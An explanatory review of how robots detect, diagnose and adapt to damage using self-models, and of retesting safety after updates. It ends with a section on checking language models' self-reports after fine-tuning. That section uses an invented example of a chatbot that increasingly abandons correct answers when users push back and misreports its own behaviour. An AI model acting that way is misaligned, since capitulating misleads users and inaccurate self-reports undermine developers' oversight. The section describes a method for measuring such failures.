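A self-model normally predicts an outcome from a command. An engineer can also run it in reverse by searching for the command that would explain the observed outcome. If that command differs from the one the robot sent, the difference is a clue to the fault.

Chen and colleagues did this with a robot arm surrounded by five depth cameras. Their self-model is a neural network that takes the arm's joint angles and a point in space, and returns the distance from that point to the arm's surface, so it can predict the shape of the whole arm in any pose. To infer the joint angles from the arm's shape, they took one 3D view of the arm, tried many random sets of angles, and kept the set whose predicted shape best matched the view.

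Researchers made two changes to a robot arm. In one, they unplugged a motor's data cable, which left its joint stuck at 90°. The inferred angle for that joint stayed at about 90° regardless of the command, while the other angles matched their commands, so the motor was at fault. In the other, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The prediction error rose, but all the inferred angles still matched the commands, so the motors were working and the shape of the arm had changed.

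One view is enough to infer the joint angles, but not always to identify the fault. If a joint is stuck at 90° and the robot commands it to move to 90°, it looks healthy. If the robot commands 70° and the inferred angle is 90°, the joint could be stuck or off by 20°. Commanding 40° next would distinguish the two, since a stuck joint would stay at 90° and an offset one would move to 60°.

Chen and colleagues' method assumes that either a motor has broken or the robot's shape has changed, but not both, so it treats anything that doesn't look like a broken motor as a new shape. They leave combined and more complex changes for later work. The method could mistake a bent link for a broken motor, because turning the neighbouring joint in the model might reproduce the bent arm's shape better than the true angles would. The paper also presents individual examples rather than a success rate over many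 faults.

The cameras are separate from the arm, so a broken motor can't affect their readings, but faults in the images can still affect the diagnosis. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) found that blur and noise in camera images made visual self-models worse at predicting body shape and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from its background brought performance almost back to normal.

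After each change, Chen and colleagues continued training the old self-model on new views of the arm. This retraining needed 50 examples and 100 passes through them, and took an average of 8.13 minutes on one graphics processor. Training the original model had taken about a day, with 7,888 recorded examples. The retraining didn't use the diagnosis, because the procedure was the same for the broken motor and the attached stick. The diagnosis is still useful to a mechanic, who needs to know which motor to replace. Some other methods search directly for behaviour that works, without building a model of the damage. Avtges and colleagues note that these methods often depend on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation of the healthy one.

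### Finding missing legs with one motion sensor

Few robots work inside a ring of depth cameras. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) describes a method that finds which leg parts a six-legged robot has lost, using a single motion sensor on its body. A simulator predicts how the body would roll, pitch and turn with any combination of parts missing, and the method searches for the combination that best explains the recorded motion. Each leg has three links, and a link can't be present if the one before it is missing, so there are four possibilities per leg and 4⁶ = 4,096 possible bodies.

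A genetic algorithm searches the possible bodies without simulating every one. It starts with ten random bodies, keeps the five whose simulated motion fits best, replaces the rest with mixtures and random variations of those five, and repeats this for 20 generations. Before each comparison, a filter removes fast vibrations and lines up the two recordings in time. Without this filter, noise and delays sometimes made a wrong body fit better than the right one.

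The method correctly identified the damaged legs in 16 of 18 tests and took just under ten minutes on average. It was correct in all 14 tests with two damaged legs, but in only two of the four with one. In the two failures, it also reported damage to an undamaged leg. The robot walks on two alternating groups of three legs. Losing one leg from a group tips the body in much the same way as losing two, only less severely, and a slippery floor can hide the difference.

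The method's estimate of how many links were missing was unreliable even when it identified the right legs. A missing link weighs little compared with the body, and if the shortened leg doesn't touch the ground, removing another link barely changes the motion. The experimenters had also locked the links out of the way instead of detaching them, so the real robot carried weight that the simulated one didn't.

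Farghdani and colleagues recorded only the robot's normal gait, because random test movements could have caused more damage. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson took the opposite approach. Using only the normal gait probably explains some of the confusion between legs in the same group, which always move together. Lifting one leg at a time might have helped distinguish them. Farghdani and colleagues list better movements for diagnosis as future work. They also exclude sensor faults from their definition of damage, so their method could diagnose a faulty motion sensor only as a missing leg.

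### Matching the error to the effects of a fault

A robot with a large learned world model may have neither a simulator of its body nor a short list of faults. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, use the world model itself to work out what a fault would look like. The world model stays frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. ACTUS looks for actuation shifts, which are consistent differences between the action the robot commands and the action it performs:

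Performed action = *T* × commanded action

*T* is a transformation such as a rotation or a gain. A rotation of 10° sends every movement 10° off course, and a gain of 0.6 shortens every movement by 40%. For movements in a plane, ACTUS considers four types of shift: a rotation, an overall gain, a difference in gain between the two axes, and a shear, which skews the directions of movement.

The world model can predict how the next latent state would differ if the action were slightly rotated or weakened. ACTUS calculates how much each number in the predicted latent state would change per unit of each type of shift. The table of these effects is the Jacobian. ACTUS then checks how closely the residual, the observed latent state minus the predicted one, follows the pattern that each shift would produce. For one type of shift, if the errors in the latent numbers are independent, the calculation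 is:

Shift score = sum of (effect × residual / noise variance)

Information = sum of (effect² / noise variance)

Estimated shift = total score / total information

Test statistic = (total score)² / (κ × total information)

The totals cover a window of several steps. The factor κ, which comes from nominal data and is at least 1, allows for model errors that persist from one step to the next. The last formula is a Rao statistic, a standard test statistic that needs only the healthy model and its rate of change. With several types of shift, the same formulas use vectors and matrices.

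Suppose the latent state has three numbers, each with a noise variance of 1, and raising a motor's gain by 1 would change them by 2, 1 and 0. The gain falls by 0.4, which changes the latent state by −0.8, −0.4 and 0. The world model also has an error of 1.5 in the third number, so the residual is −0.8, −0.4 and 1.5. The score is 2 × (−0.8) + 1 × (−0.4) + 0 × 1.5 = −2, and the information is 2² + 1² = 5. The estimated change in gain is −2/5 = −0.4, which is correct. The world model's error doesn't affect the estimate because the gain has no effect on the third number.

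If 20 steps all give this residual and κ is 1, the test statistic is 40²/100 = 16. For a healthy motor, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The squared residuals add up to 61 over the same 20 steps, close to the normal 60, so monitoring total prediction error would not detect the change.

For larger shifts, the effects change, so ACTUS recalculates them at the current estimate and repeats the process five times. It identifies the main type of shift by scaling each estimate by how precisely the data determine it and picking the largest. Error that none of the shifts can explain is a sign of some other disturbance.

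### Why total prediction error can fall after damage

A shift affects only a few directions in the latent state, but total prediction error includes every number in it. In the example, the lost gain adds 16 to the expected sum of squared residuals over 20 steps. If the latent state had 200 numbers instead of three, that sum would normally be about 4,000 with a standard deviation of 89. An extra 16 would be too small to notice in the sum, but the expected effect on the test statistic would still be 16.

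Bias in the world model can also hide a shift. Suppose the model was slightly wrong from the start and predicts movements as if the motor's gain were 0.9, when a healthy motor's gain is 1.0. The predictions then have a steady error while the motor is healthy, and the error disappears when the motor wears down to 0.9. ACTUS avoids this by measuring the bias on nominal data and comparing later estimates with it.

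A weaker motor also moves the robot less, and a model usually makes smaller errors about smaller movements. Suppose the noise in the three latent numbers is proportional to the distance moved. At a gain of 0.6, its variance falls to 36% of normal, and the expected squared error from noise falls from 3 to 1.08 per step. The lost gain adds 0.8, for a total of 1.88, so the total prediction error has dropped by more than a third even though the motor has lost 40% of its gain. The error rose sharply when Cao and Bansal's simulated car entered the slippery zone, but that car was moving further than predicted. An engineer who monitors total error should therefore set an alarm for unusually low values as well as high ones.

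### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues tested detection on 254 shifts in three simulated tasks: PushT (a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place), TwoRoom (navigation), and Cube (an arm moves a cube). They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random window of shifted data higher than a random normal window, so guessing gives 0.5. On the weakest shifts, total prediction error had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. ACTUS's AUROC was up to 0.38 higher.

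The theory behind ACTUS also predicts that detectability depends on the number of steps multiplied by the square of the shift, so a shift half as large takes four times as many steps to detect. With windows of 20 steps, the measured AUROC was within 0.05 of the predicted value. Before deployment, an engineer can use the theory to check whether a monitor could catch the smallest harmful change in time.

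After an alarm, ACTUS applies the inverse of the estimated shift to each command. The table shows how often the robot then completed its task.

| Condition | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 87.3% | 52.0% |
| Shift, no correction | 65.0% | 37.8% |
| Shift, corrected by ACTUS | 86.2% | 43.2% |
| Shift, corrected with the true value after one block of actions | 86.4% | 44.0% |

The last row shows that better estimates would have added almost nothing. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining loss on Cube to the time before the correction starts and to corrected commands that exceed the permitted range. Five methods that instead retrained the world model or added a trainable correction to it gained at most 2.3 percentage points, and on both tasks four of them did worse than no correction. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods may perform poorly because they fit many parameters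 to a few observations and absorb the actuator's fault into the model of the world.

ACTUS had a lot of data in these tests because it pooled 50 episodes with the same shift. A single robot has to collect its episodes one after another. In a separate test on Cube, one robot took no more than 16 episodes to achieve 86% of the gain available from knowing the true shift.

Li and colleagues tested attribution with shifts that combined two types, such as a rotation and a gain. ACTUS correctly identified the dominant type in 22 of 24 cases on PushT, 22 of 24 on TwoRoom and 15 of 16 on Cube. Rotation and shear are the easiest to confuse, because they change the predicted latent state in similar ways.

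### A joint offset that the joint sensors missed

Li and colleagues also used a real robot arm with a fixed camera and a camera on its wrist. They offset the base joint by 10° without changing the joint's own readings, as might happen if a joint slipped relative to its sensor. The joint sensors showed the arm in the right place, but ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1° from the wrist camera's images.

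With the offset uncorrected, the arm's reaches ended 36–38 mm from where they would have ended without it. Correcting for the estimated rotation reduced this to 3.0–5.5 mm. Repeating a reach with no offset gave differences of 3.2–5.1 mm, so the correction was about as good as the arm's precision allowed. In another test, the experimenters drew three shifts at random and kept them sealed until the session. ACTUS achieved 92–94% of the improvement that the true values would have given. All these shifts were artificial and fitted the form that ACTUS assumes, but changes caused by a bent or loose joint might not.

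### Shifts smaller than the variation between sessions

Part of a world model's error can stay constant throughout a session and then change, perhaps because the lighting is different the next day. ACTUS can be unable to distinguish this constant error from a shift. Li and colleagues prove that a shift smaller than the usual variation between sessions cannot be reliably detected within a single session, however many episodes the robot runs.

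Suppose a healthy motor's estimated gain varies between sessions around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and today's estimate is 0.97. More data from today's session will make the estimate more precise, but won't show whether the motor has lost 3% of its gain or the difference is normal variation between sessions. This ambiguity matters only for small changes, since a loss of 40% is more than 13 standard deviations.

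The solution is to compare each measurement with one taken in the same session while the robot was known to be healthy. If the robot measures 0.97 while the motor is healthy and 0.94 an hour later, subtracting cancels the session's error and leaves a real loss of 0.03. The precision then depends only on the amount of data in the two measurements. Li and colleagues could do this on the real arm because they controlled when the shift began. An operator whose robot was damaged overnight has no healthy recording from that morning and needs another reference, such as an undamaged joint or an object at a known position.

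### Faults that produce the same readings

A change can be attributed to a particular fault only if different faults have different effects. Taheri, Han and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition for this in *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning*. They treat each fault's effect on the measurements and their rates of change as a direction in space. A fault can be isolated if no combination of the other faults' effects could reproduce its direction. Otherwise, no fixed weighting of the measurements can isolate it at that moment. The directions depend on what the system is doing, so two faults may be separable in one pose but not in another.

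Faults with similar effects are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a weak motor changes two measurements by equal amounts, while a faulty sensor changes them in the ratio 1 to 0.9. The directions of these two changes are only 3° apart. If either fault is possible, the uncertainty about the size of each is 19 times as large as it would be if the engineer could rule out the other. Reducing the uncertainty to that level takes about 360 times as much data.

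A model can predict well but still be poor at telling faults apart. *LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) simulated a system of tanks in which one of two pumps lost 40% or 60% of its effectiveness. Its method freezes the part of the model that predicts from past measurements, re-estimates each pump's effect on the tank levels, and compares the result with a healthy reference. Twenty minutes after the fault began, this had identified the right pump in 113 of 120 recordings. Matching the same model's errors to the healthy pumps' effects identified the right pump in 89. The same matching with a different neural network identified it in only 57 and left the other 63 ambiguous, even though that network predicted healthy tank levels more accurately and detected all 120 faults.

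The result also depended on each pump's commands being varied independently. If two pumps always speed up and slow down together, the data can't show which one has weakened, and Niggemann's method is designed to report that the answer is undetermined. He warns that sensor errors can look like a change in an actuator's effect. ACTUS is probably vulnerable to this too, since a fixed camera knocked round by 10° could make correct movements look rotated.

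Even a correct attribution may not identify the root cause. In a simulated chemical plant, the pressure of an incoming material dropped and the controller compensated by adjusting a valve. Niggemann's method pointed to that valve in 248 of 249 evaluations, but the valve was only where the effect appeared. A change in a pump's effect could come from a damaged pump or from greater resistance in the pipes, and someone has to inspect the equipment to find out which. A layered conflict check can also single out one motor among four without showing why that motor is different.

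The weak motor and the faulty sensor in the first example show what no method can settle from one sensor alone:

Reading = sensor scale × motor gain × command

If the sensor reads 0.6 at full command, the motor's gain could be 0.6 with a perfect sensor, the sensor's scale could be 0.6 with a perfect motor, or the gain could be 0.8 and the scale 0.75. The readings determine only the product of gain and scale, so neither more of the same readings nor a better algorithm can separate the two. The engineer needs a second sensor that doesn't share the fault, such as the wrist camera in Li and colleagues' test, or a known reference, such as the mechanical stop at 90°.

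The reference has to be known independently. *SCALAR* (2018) describes how to calibrate a robot arm and its laser scanner together by scanning three flat surfaces. The surfaces' positions were among the 39 unknowns, and an analysis showed that they couldn't be fully separated from the geometry of the arm's first link. A shifted surface and a misaligned link can produce the same scans, so someone would have to measure the surfaces separately to tell which had moved.

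If no such check is available, the most precise correct answer may be a short list, such as "the motor or the sensor of this joint". The robot then needs a plan that is acceptable in either case.

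## What to do after an alarm

An alarm often comes before anyone knows its cause. If a leg may have a weak motor or a faulty sensor, the robot can first switch to a gait that hardly uses that leg. Once the robot is safe, it can give its old prior less weight, replace it with one that engineers prepared in advance, or learn a new self-model. The engineers then still have to show that the robot is fit to resume work.

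### Falling back to a safe behaviour

In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues recommend tying each warning signal to a response, such as measuring again, slowing down, replanning, switching to a backup controller or stopping. The robot can do any of these without knowing what caused the alarm, and can undo most of them if the alarm proves false. But a cautious robot gets less done and collects less evidence about what changed.

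A fallback can also start too late, even when the alarm is right. Suppose a wheeled robot travels at 1 metre per second and brakes with its drive motors. Healthy motors slow it by 2 metres per second each second, so it stops within 0.25 metres. If the motors' gain falls to 60% of normal, it needs 0.42 metres. If the monitor takes ten readings a second and needs four to raise the alarm, the robot travels another 0.4 metres before it starts braking. It then needs 0.82 metres in total, and an engineer who planned the emergency stop for a healthy robot would have allowed less than a third of that.

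Stopping isn't always safe, since a drone that cuts its motors falls. A backup can fail for the same reason as the main planner if the two share a camera or latent state.

### Keeping the old prior but trusting it less

A self-model of the intact body can still be a good guide to what to try, even if it is wrong about the damaged body. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used such a model to help a damaged six-legged robot find a new way of walking within about a minute.

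Before any damage, they used a simulation of the intact robot to build a map of about 13,000 gaits. Each gait has 36 settings for the size and timing of the joint movements. The map groups gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground and keeps only the fastest gait found of each type. To fill it, the algorithm repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes it at random, simulates the result, and stores it if it is faster than the current gait of its type. This took 40 million rounds and about two weeks on one multi-core computer, but it has to happen only once per robot design.

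The simulated speeds become the mean of a Gaussian process, and every prediction starts with the same low confidence because the real robot hasn't tried any of the gaits:

Predicted speed = speed in the map + correction from tests so far

After a single test, the correction to the prediction for any other gait is almost exactly the error in that test multiplied by the similarity of the two gaits. One bad result therefore rules out a whole family of similar gaits but barely affects the rest. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait and the damaged robot reaches only 0.05. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, a gait that differs only in keeping one leg on the ground for an extra quarter of the time has a similarity of 0.75, so its prediction falls by 0.19. If the leg instead goes from never touching the ground to always touching it, the similarity is 0.06 and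 the prediction falls by less than 0.02.

The robot next tries the gait with the highest score, which is the predicted speed plus a small bonus for uncertainty. It stops when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed the updated map predicts for any gait. This target falls as tested gaits turn out slower than predicted. For example, if the highest prediction drops from 0.32 to 0.25, a measured speed of 0.225 is enough. Cully and colleagues also set a limit of 20 trials, which only 2 of their 240 runs on the real robot reached.

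They ran the method 40 times in each of six conditions and compared it with a standard gait in which two groups of three legs alternate. The table gives median speeds in metres per second for the new gaits.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
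| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median run took 66 seconds and eight trials. The recovered speeds look best when compared with the standard gait, which was slow even on the undamaged robot. The damaged robots reached between 53% and 75% of the 0.32 speed that the method achieved on an undamaged robot.

The old prior helped because the damage spoiled some gaits far more than others. With the middle left leg missing, the gaits that still worked well were mostly those that used that leg least, and the map already contained them. The prior also shortened the list of candidates. Cully and colleagues found no working gait when they searched all 36 settings directly with ordinary Bayesian optimisation. They consider the reduction from 36 settings to six measures of behaviour the key component, so the shortlist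 may have mattered more than the accuracy of the predicted speeds.

This prior would help less if no gait in the map worked on the damaged robot. It could also work poorly after a change that slows every gait equally, such as a weak battery. Each disappointing test would lower the predicted speeds only for similar gaits, so the map would still predict high speeds for the rest, and the robot would keep searching even if its first gait was the best available. Adding a single factor for overall speed would fix this after one or two tests. A damaged robot can also flip over while trying a gait, so the method suits robots that can survive a fall.

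### Choosing among several priors

If engineers can foresee several kinds of damage, they can prepare a prior for each one and have the robot use whichever makes the new data most probable. Suppose the robot with the weak motor has a second prior for the gain, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Four readings averaging 0.6 are about 600 times as probable under this prior as under the old one. After switching to it, the robot estimates the gain at 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.045, about half the uncertainty it would have after starting from a wide prior.

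If no prior on the list matches the true gain, the robot can replace one wrong prior with another. For example, if the true gain is 0.75 and four readings average exactly that, the data favour the prior at 0.6 by about five to one, and the updated estimate is 0.63, which is too low.

Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019) address this problem in *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* with APROL, a method that chooses a prior and corrects it. They simulated a six-legged robot under 57 combinations of leg damage and floor friction. Each simulation produced a repertoire, a list of short movements and the displacement each should cause. On the real robot, a separate Gaussian process for each repertoire learns how the actual displacements differ from the listed ones.

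APROL scores each repertoire by how well it has predicted the results so far:

Score = average closeness + *m* × √(ln *n* / *N*)

Closeness is 1 when the robot moves exactly as the repertoire predicted and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The second term is a bonus for repertoires that the robot has rarely used. In it, *n* is the total number of movements so far, *N* is the number from this repertoire, and *m* sets how much to explore. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives the repertoire's weight. The robot multiplies this weight by each movement's probability of reaching the next point on its route, and chooses the movement with the highest result. The weights are a rule of thumb, not posterior probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, a repertoire that kept predicting badly would soon have almost no weight, whereas an average score levels off.

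A related rule, most likely expected improvement, applies when a robot repeats one task and can start each trial afresh. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new behaviour should beat the best one so far. A prior can predict a large improvement only because it is wrong, so the rule also accounts for how likely the observations are under each prior. Kaushik and colleagues report that with this rule, a simulated damaged robot learned to climb stairs in fewer than ten trials, using priors for different kinds of damage and stair heights. They point out that a repertoire for flat ground would be a poor prior for stairs.

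In 40 simulated runs, a robot using APROL reached its goal in fewer steps than the same robot using a single prior picked at random, even when the robot could also learn corrections to that prior. It did about as well with APROL as with a single prior that closely matched the damage and the floor. APROL's advantage is therefore that nobody has to know beforehand which prior will fit. APROL also beat a version that chose among repertoires but never corrected them, as expected when none of the 57 repertoires matches the real situation exactly.

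Kaushik and colleagues then blocked a leg on a real robot and ran it eight times. The robot reached its goal every time within 30 three-second movements, and recovered up to 88% of the intact robot's performance, measured by time taken. Unlike Cully and colleagues' method, APROL doesn't need anyone to return the robot to its starting position between trials. But each repertoire required 500,000 simulated movements, and a longer list of priors can slow adaptation because the robot has more to try.

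The original prior should stay on the list because a recharged battery or a new motor can make it accurate again. The robot can then switch back to it instead of relearning it.

### Relearning the self-model

Relearning makes sense when no stored prior fits, or when the robot needs accurate predictions for many tasks. The effort required depends on how much of the old model the robot can reuse.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) trained a self-model of a four-joint arm on images from one ordinary camera, whereas Chen and colleagues used five depth cameras. Given the joint angles and a point in space, the model predicts whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera can see it there. They combined these predictions into an image of the arm's outline and trained the model to make it match the camera's image. The original training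 used 10,000 images.

Hu and colleagues imitated damage from an overload by replacing one link of the arm with a bent one, then continued training the old model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images. The model's predictions came to match the arm again. The arm has at most a second to reach each pose, so 100 images take under two minutes of movement and 10,000 take up to about three hours. They measured recovery by how well the predicted outline matched the image, which is weaker evidence than success at a task. Their set-up also depends on a plain background and an arm painted in known colours.

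A robot can adapt much faster if it has learned about damage in advance. Avtges and colleagues built a soft wrist with six actuators, each a flexible lattice tube. The lattice has 54 places where someone could cut a link or melt links together. The researchers collected 371 minutes of data from intact and damaged actuators, then trained one network to compress the pattern of damage into three numbers and another to predict force from those numbers and the actuator's deformation.

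After new damage, the method leaves both networks unchanged. It picks 30 representative kinds of damage, predicts the forces each would produce, and finds the weighted sum of these predictions that best fits the measured forces. The weights come from a least-squares calculation, which is much quicker than retraining a network. The whole process takes 37 seconds for a single actuator: 30 to collect data, five to prepare it and two to compute. The method reduced the mean squared error of the force readings by an average of 87% across cuts at different points on the lattice.

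The whole wrist needed 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing on a laptop. In a demonstration, a robot arm used only the wrist's force readings to slide along a curved surface. Before damage, the wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After one burn, one cut and adaptation, the average over three trials was also 85%. Without adaptation, the wrist lost contact and failed before the end of the path.

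The method also handled repairs. Gluing a cut link left an actuator about 9% stiffer or less stiff than it was originally, so a mechanic couldn't simply restore the old model. But adaptation requires a reliable force measurement, from a separate sensor or a known weight, and a robot far from its workshop may have neither. Avtges and colleagues mention informally that the method coped with wear and abrasion, though they didn't include either in their list of damage.

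Most of the work in these fast methods happens before the damage, in weeks of simulation or hours of recordings. A system can therefore realistically adapt within seconds only if the damage resembles something in those simulations or recordings.

### Whether to diagnose the damage first

Robotics researchers disagree about whether a damaged robot should find out what is wrong before looking for a new behaviour. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) argue that it usually shouldn't. Their robot keeps the self-model of its intact body and learns which gaits that model still predicts correctly.

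T-Resilience evolves a population of 100 gaits in simulation over 1,000 generations. Every 40 generations, the real robot tries one gait for three seconds and compares the distance it covered with the distance the self-model predicted. A regression model learns to estimate this mismatch from the pattern of footfalls. The search then favours gaits that are fast in simulation and have a small expected mismatch. If a leg is broken, gaits that depend on it perform differently in reality than in simulation, so the search moves away from them without identifying the broken leg.

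Koos and colleagues tested this on a six-legged robot with five kinds of damage, doing five runs for each. Each run took 25 trials and about 20 minutes. The median gaits covered 30 to 65 centimetres in three seconds. In the same time, the standard gait covered 78 centimetres on the intact robot but at most 26 after damage.

They also built their own version of the self-modelling method of Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, which diagnoses the damage first. It took about 250 minutes per run and found no working gait for any of the three kinds of damage they tested. Koos and colleagues argue that such a method spends effort on parts of the body that don't matter for the task and needs too many trials to identify a whole body reliably. Cully and colleagues add that diagnostic sensors are expensive, and that a robot can misdiagnose itself or have no plan for the fault it finds.

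The comparison is weaker evidence against diagnosis than it looks, because the self-modelling method also produced poor gaits on the undamaged robot. Koos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the gap between simulation and reality. Their method repeatedly checked gaits on the real robot during the search, while the self-modelling method optimised its gait entirely in simulation. A method that diagnosed the damage and also checked gaits on the real robot during the search might have done much better.

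Avtges and colleagues argue for self-modelling. Searching for a behaviour that works can be excellent for one well-defined task, but it leaves the robot without a model of its body. A wrist that has to report forces, for example, can't do that just by moving better. Unlike a new gait, which only helps the robot walk, a new self-model can be used for every later task.

Search methods also tend to need a damaged robot that still resembles its healthy simulation, as Koos and colleagues partly concede. When their robot lost a hind leg, it tipped over in about half of the trials, and T-Resilience did not clearly beat a simple local search. They suggest that after severe, lasting damage, a robot could update its self-model first and then run T-Resilience on the new one. Diagnosis has become much less demanding since 2013. ACTUS, for example, estimates a few numbers instead of an entire body. But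 it does so by assuming what kind of change has occurred, so the objection about unforeseen damage still stands.

The two approaches also overlap. APROL comes from the research group that argued against diagnosis, but when it gives most weight to the repertoire for a blocked left leg, it has made a rough diagnosis. Searching for a gait is the better choice for a robot that only has to walk back to its base. A robot that has to keep doing varied work can search first and identify the damage later, partly from the data the search produced.

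An outdated self-model can even reveal measurement errors. In several experiments, the local search settled on gaits that made the robot's camera software greatly overestimate the distance covered. T-Resilience avoided such gaits because the measured distance differed from the self-model's prediction.

### Tests to repeat before resuming work

A robot that walks well again may still be unsafe. Wang and colleagues stress that successful adaptation is not evidence that earlier safety claims still hold, and they describe what different updates can invalidate. The right-hand column lists a suggested test for each.

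| What changed | What it can invalidate | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Calibration of the latent state | Record new baseline errors and reset the alarm thresholds |
| Dynamics model | Uncertainty margins and safety filters | Compare forecasts with outcomes, especially near contact and near failure |
| Cost function | Ranking of plans | Check that dangerous plans still rank below safe ones |
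| Sensors or software | Limits on timing | Measure the delay between a reading and the resulting action |

One recommendation is to test an update offline first, on a fixed set of normal and difficult scenarios. The updated model then runs alongside the old one or with limited authority, while engineers record errors, interventions and recoveries. If the results get worse, they can stop the learning, restore the previous version, restrict what the robot may do or ask for a human review.

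Damage complicates the offline stage because a model that correctly describes a bent arm should do badly on recordings of the straight one. Engineers therefore can't require it to pass every old prediction test. Safety requirements, such as a minimum distance from people, still apply, but engineers have to make new recordings of the changed body for the prediction tests.

A search may have tried its chosen gait only once, and a few more successful trials don't show that the robot will rarely fall. After eight independent trials without a fall, the fall rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim that the robot falls in fewer than 1% of trials, at the same confidence, it would need 299 in a row without a fall. Until then, the engineers can let it work where a fall would do little harm.

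Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence on automatically recertifying world models that keep updating. In their survey of humanoid robots, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that existing systems don't explicitly prevent an update from removing a safety-critical ability, and that safeguards largely overlook changes to the robot's body. They propose measuring a safety-regression rate along with how quickly a robot adapts and how much it forgets. They note a trend towards storing updates in small, reversible modules instead of the main model's weights, which should make a bad update easier to undo.

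### Adapting on a false alarm

If the alarm was false, adapting can turn an accurate self-model into a wrong one. Suppose four readings from a healthy motor average 0.75. Noise produces an average that low or lower about six times in 1,000 batches, which is often enough to matter for a robot that tests itself all day. If the robot replaces its old prior with a wide one, it estimates the gain at 0.76 and switches to the gait that hardly uses the motor. It then loses 0.2 of reward each time it walks and gets almost no new readings that could correct the mistake.

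Low readings trigger the alarm, so the readings behind a false alarm are unusually low and make a poor basis for a new estimate. A robot that takes four fresh readings after a false alarm, before relearning, will usually find that nothing is wrong. Discounting the old prior is also safer than discarding it. With the robust mixture prior described earlier, the same four readings give an estimate of 0.91, and the robot keeps its gait.

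Misdiagnosing a real mismatch can do similar damage. If a robot in deep mud mistakes the mud's resistance for a weaker motor and lowers its estimate of the motor's gain from 1 to 0.6, it will send commands 67% too strong when it returns to firm ground.

The fallback can create false evidence of damage. Wang and colleagues warn about records that confuse the action a policy proposed with the action the robot performed. Suppose the policy commands a full output of 1.0, a safety filter cuts it to 0.5, and a healthy motor delivers 0.5. If the log keeps only the original command, the motor appears to have lost half its gain. A model trained on this log learns damage that never happened, and its new predictions may cause more interventions. The log therefore needs to record both commands and when the filter intervened.

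How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the method. Cully and colleagues leave the alarm threshold to the user and leave open what happens if the search starts too early, but their tests on an undamaged robot partly show the effect. The robot finished its search in a median of 24 seconds and three trials, and found a faster gait than the standard one. The only downsides were the time and the risk of a fall. Overwriting a self-model can do more lasting harm, so the engineers should run the frozen copy of the old model alongside the new one on fresh readings for a while. If the old model predicts those readings better, the robot should go back to it.

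## Language models after fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a language model can keep a frozen copy of the original and run both versions on the same prompts. But they can't test every situation the new model will encounter, so they may also want to ask it how it would behave. To check whether its answers match its new behaviour, they need re-elicitation, which means measuring the behaviour again after fine-tuning and scoring the model's self-reports against both the new and old measurements.

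### Scoring a self-report against both versions

Suppose developers measure how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The rate is 20% before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards (all figures here are invented). When the developers ask the fine-tuned model how often it would do this, its answers average 25%. This is much closer to the old rate than the new one, so its self-model seems to be out of date.

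A fine-tuned model that describes itself inaccurately may be describing chatbots in general rather than its earlier self. To check, the developers can ask it the same question about a typical AI assistant, and ask several other models about themselves. If all the answers are close to 25%, the model's average answer contains nothing specific to it, either before or after fine-tuning. The developers should also ask the original model about itself, because an account that was already wrong before fine-tuning isn't out of date.

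Averages can hide the difference, so it helps to compare the answers topic by topic:

| Topic | Old rate | New rate | Self-report | Answer about AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10% | 75% | 15% | 30% |
| History | 15% | 65% | 20% | 20% |
| Physics | 25% | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Biology | 30% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Average | 20% | 60% | 25% | 25% |

The self-reports correlate at +1.0 with the old rates and −0.99 with the new ones. The answers about AI in general correlate at only −0.2 with the old rates and +0.3 with the new ones. In this case, the self-reports describe the old model. A real test would need dozens of topics, since four can easily correlate this strongly by chance.

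The developers also need to check whether the self-reports are too high or too low overall. Self-reports of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would correlate perfectly with the new rates but be 35 points too low on every topic. The measured rates also contain error, and a rate of 60% from 100 conversations has a standard error of about 5 points. Blandfort and Pawar allow for this by calculating the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise, and leave out behaviour that is too noisy or too constant to rank.

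### Self-reports that followed the change

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) directly tested updating a model's self-model. They asked models to predict a property of their own short response to a prompt, such as its second character. Without special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 such questions, with the correct answers taken from its actual responses. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

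Further training on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed GPT-4o's behaviour. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its responses had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had shifted towards the new behaviour, but nearly two-thirds were still wrong. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

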